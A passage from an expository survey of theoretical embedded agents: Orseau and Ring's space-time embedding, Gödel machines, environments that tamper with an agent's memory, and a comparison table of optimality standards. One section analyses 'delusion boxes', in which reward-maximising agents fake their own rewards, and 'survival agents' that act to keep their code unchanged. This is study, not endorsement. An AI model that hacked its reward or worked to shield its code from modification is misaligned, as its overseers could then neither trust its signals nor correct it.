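In the second stage, the program and memory become part of the environment, although an outside device still runs the program instantly. The policy proposes its successor, but the environment determines which policy runs next. For example, a technician might install an update, or a fault might erase some of the code. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent there is now an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Therefore, no agent can do as well as every other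 agent in all environments, even in the long run.

In the third stage, the environment also runs the program. The limit of *t* steps disappears, because the environment determines how much the agent can compute. The limit of *l* bits remains for the initial program, which might otherwise be infinitely long. Later versions may be longer. The value of what has happened up to step *k* − 1 is

*V*(π₁…πₖ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₖ | π₁…πₖ₋₁) · [γₖ · *u*(π₁…πₖ) + *V*(π₁…πₖ)]

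The sum runs over every possible πₖ, and the symbols have these meanings:

- π₁ is the initial content of the agent's memory, including its program, and πₖ is the content at step *k*.
- ρ is the probability that the environment turns the earlier contents into πₖ.
- *u* is the utility, between 0 and 1, of everything up to step *k*.
- γₖ is the weight of step *k*. For a fixed lifetime, it can be the same up to *T* and 0 afterwards.

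The value is the weighted utility of the next step plus the value of everything after it, averaged over all the ways the environment might change the agent's memory. The best agent is the π₁ of at most *l* bits with the highest value. Actions and observations no longer appear separately, because both are changes in the environment.

Orseau and Ring picture the environment as a multi-tape Turing machine in which one tape holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other working tape, and no second computer runs the agent's program. Any head that reaches this tape can read or overwrite the agent's code.

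The other illustration is a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that all change at once according to their neighbours. With *l* = 10,000, the designer chooses the initial state of a square of 100 × 100 cells. The utility is 1 as long as a particular pattern, the agent's "heart", stays intact, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the agent has to avoid them. If the heart has a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed in each step, the design's value over three equally weighted steps is (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51)/3 = 0.65. Reducing the risk to 5 per cent raises the value to 0.90.

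The grid limits how fast this agent can think. In the Game of Life, an effect spreads by at most one cell per step, so a warning from the edge of the square takes at least about 50 steps to reach a heart at the centre. An agent that reacts too slowly loses its heart, so the value equation needs no separate rule about computing time.

The equation's generality makes it hard to use. Orseau and Ring concede that it makes reasoning about an agent's actions less explicit than Russell's approach does, and that we know very little about ρ, which has to describe the universe we live in.

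### Whether a Gödel machine can foresee changes to its own code

Orseau and Ring claim that AIXI, AIXI(t,l) and the Gödel machine cannot predict, even in principle, that someone will change their code or memory. They allow one restricted exception, in which outsiders could offer a Gödel machine new code, possibly with a proof that it is better, and the machine could adopt the code after checking the proof.

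For AIXI, the claim is largely right. AIXI assumes when planning that it will choose the best action at every later step, and this choice takes place outside every environment it considers. It can still predict some kinds of destruction. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau gives the example of an anvil falling on a robot's body. An agent like AIXI can predict that its sensors and motors will stop working, because they are part of the environment, but it cannot represent damage to the process that chooses its actions. AIXI(t,l) has the same limitation because it judges programs by AIXI's predictions.

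The claim is too strong for the Gödel machine. In Schmidhuber's model of the hardware, the environment can in principle affect any part of the state. His standard axioms let the environment change only the inputs, but a designer can write others. An axiom could state that a technician has a 1 per cent chance each year of replacing part of the software. The expected utility would then include those futures, and the machine might prove that it should make a backup copy. Schmidhuber already allows for hardware errors, which also change the software without an instruction from the program. Orseau and Ring further claim that a Gödel machine can neither predict nor control effects on its own hardware, which is hard to reconcile with Schmidhuber's machine that spends ten years building faster hardware.

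A Gödel machine's axioms can describe a machine whose memory others may alter, but the Global Optimality Theorem holds only for a machine whose memory is safe from such changes. Anyone who can change the memory can change an unfinished proof, the candidate program or *switchbit*. The machine might then accept a "proof" that does not follow from the axioms, or run a program that it never proved anything about.

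Orseau's criticism in the interview is more modest. He says the Gödel machine is not formal enough to determine whether and how it works. He also argues that it searches too slowly, because Levin's search can quickly test each program it tries, while a Gödel machine must also search for a proof about each proposed improvement. He compares this, very roughly, to going from exponential to doubly exponential time. The comparison would hold for a machine that first chose a rewrite and then looked for a proof. Schmidhuber's BIOPS avoids the second search by running techniques that construct the rewrite and the proof together, although these techniques may have to be longer.

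### When an agent cannot trust its memory

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) asks whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect changes to its record of past actions and observations. A deterministic agent can work out what it would have done at each point and compare that with the record. If any action differs, the record must be false.

An environment can evade this check by deleting recent entries from the agent's memory. Suppose that after every ten steps it removes the last five entries and changes the last remaining observation. The agent then continues from the altered record, so all its recorded actions are ones it would have taken. After 1,000 steps, its memory contains only 500 entries, and the agent cannot notice the 100 alterations.

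A reliable clock would reveal the missing entries, but an environment that can predict what the agent would have done can still replace the whole record with an invented one of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue that an agent that seeks rewards or correct predictions eventually becomes predictable in some environments, which can then fool it this way infinitely often. They argue that an agent that seeks knowledge remains unpredictable, so its environment can fool it only finitely many times. They do not prove these claims, and they do not rule out that some systematic change to the record could fool the knowledge-seeking agent too.

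Orseau and Ring prove that a random policy can be better than every deterministic one. In their example, the environment records the agent's second action. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 for any other action. If the agent repeats the recorded action, it gets no reward and its memory is reset to its earlier state. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it never gets a reward. An agent that chooses at random between two actions gets an average reward of 1/2 per step. With ten actions, the average would be 0.9. Orseau and Ring give the average as one divided by the number of actions, which is right only for two. A pseudorandom number generator would not help, because the environment resets its memory too.

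An agent that knows its memory can change does not know how many steps it has run, unless its clock is safe from change. Orseau and Ring suggest that the agent should assign probabilities to possible environments based on how often and how early each would produce its present memory. They acknowledge that there may be no perfect way to do this.

### When the environment can destroy the agent

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define death as a change to the agent's code. Unlike death as missing probability, where no further input arrives, this kind of death may leave the body acting under a different program, and the environment may later restore the original code.

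They first consider immortal agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs. An agent that maximises reward can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and not using it is worth at most *P* · *r* + (1 − *P*). The agent therefore uses the box if *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds when *r* = 0.5.

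Agents that pursue a goal defined by their inputs, or that try to predict their inputs, also use the box. A knowledge-seeking agent does not keep using it, because it learns nothing from inputs it has created. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine's proofs would not stop it from using the box. If the machine's utility is the reward it receives, a program that fakes the reward does have a higher utility.

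Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximising agent with a "survival agent", which earns 1 for each step in which its code is unchanged. In a simple special case, the only possible change replaces the agent with a program that sets the box to show 0. The original agent can always fake a reward of 1 without losing information about the outside world, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. It therefore has the same utility function as the survival agent and behaves the same way. Ring and Orseau expect a similar result in more realistic cases but do not prove it.

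Survival can also conflict with learning. In one environment, the agent's code disappears for a step whenever it takes action 0. After enough experience, the survival agent never tries action 0 again, even if the action has become harmless. An agent that tries to predict its inputs must replace them with predictable ones to get its reward, and then it cannot detect approaching danger.

### Using the environment as memory

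An environment that can change an agent's memory can also add to it. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, call an observation an artifact if its occurrence guarantees that a certain other observation occurred earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page before closing a book. If she later sees the folded corner, she knows that the page was once unfolded.

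If a history contains an artifact, the agent can leave out one earlier observation without losing any information about the next observation. The proof splits the information in the full history into what the shortened history provides and what the omitted observation adds. The second part is zero because the artifact already determines the omitted observation. With several artifacts that refer to different observations, the agent can leave out one observation for each.

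The proof covers fewer cases than the definition because it assumes that the artifact also fixes when the earlier observation occurred. A folded corner, for example, does not show at which step the page was unfolded. The agent must also know what the artifact means, and storing that knowledge takes memory.

In the experiments, agents had to find a goal in a grid of 13 × 13 cells. They saw only the nine cells around them, each with a faint pattern of random dots, and their actions depended only on what they currently saw. In some versions they also saw a path or a set of geometric landmarks. Martin, Mince and colleagues measured capacity by the number of weights a simple learning program could adjust for each action. These are the average total rewards over 30 runs:

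| What the agent saw | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

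An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path earned more than three times as much as one with 64 weights that couldn't. Neural networks gained less from seeing the path. The largest two-layer network improved from 4,355 to 4,442.

The shortest path is a weak example of memory, though, because the experimenters drew it and it shows the agent where to go. The fading trail is a better test because it records the agent's own past. Martin, Mince and colleagues find that an agent with 256 weights and a trail earned significantly more reward than one with 400 weights and no trail. But agents without a trail did slightly worse with 400 weights than with 256, so the agent with a trail had a lower score to beat. At 256 weights, the trail raised the reward by 11 per cent, only about 1.4 standard errors.

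The basic idea, that a machine can use its environment as memory, does not depend on these results. The 20-cell machine described earlier cannot distinguish all sequences of 28 input bits, but it can distinguish more of them if it can leave marks in the environment and read them later. A Turing machine likewise has finitely many internal states and keeps everything else on its tape. Relying on outside memory is less safe, because whatever else can reach the marks can also change them.

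### Which standards apply to a short life

The standards differ in whether anyone can find a program that meets them and in what they guarantee to an agent with a finite lifetime.

| Standard | What the program has to match | Finding such a program | Guarantee for a short life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal order | The fastest method, up to a constant factor | Possible, for example with Levin's search | None if the constant is too large |
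| Bounded optimality | Every program for the same machine | Possible in principle if the programs, environments and lifetime are all finite | The highest expected utility the machine allows |
| Asymptotic bounded optimality | Every program on a machine *k* times slower | Possible by doubling, given good programs for known deadlines | Useful if *k* is small and the environment is complex enough |
| Orseau and Ring's best policy | Every policy within *t* steps and *l* bits | No general method | The highest expected utility within those limits |
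| Space-time embedding | Every initial program of up to *l* bits | No general method | The highest expected utility, including the risk of damage |
| Global optimality of a Gödel machine's rewrite | Continuing the machine's own search | Possible if the machine finds a proof in time | None until it finds one |

Bounded optimality and the two standards from Orseau and Ring apply fully to short lives because they count total utility and ignore no constant factors. None of them gives an agent a way to find the best program during its life, but a designer can search for it beforehand on another computer. Testing every 20-bit program in 100 known environments for a million steps each takes about 29 hours at a billion steps per second. Testing every 60-bit program the same way would take 3.7 billion years.

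The two standards from Orseau and Ring have no general method because they use universal distributions. A designer who replaces those distributions with a short list of possible worlds can test every candidate here too. In the Game of Life, an agent of 4 × 4 cells has 65,536 possible initial states. Testing each for 1,000 steps in 1,000 surroundings, on a closed grid of 100 × 100 cells, takes about a week at a billion cell updates per second. For an agent of 10 × 10 cells, the same test would take about 4 × 10²³ years.
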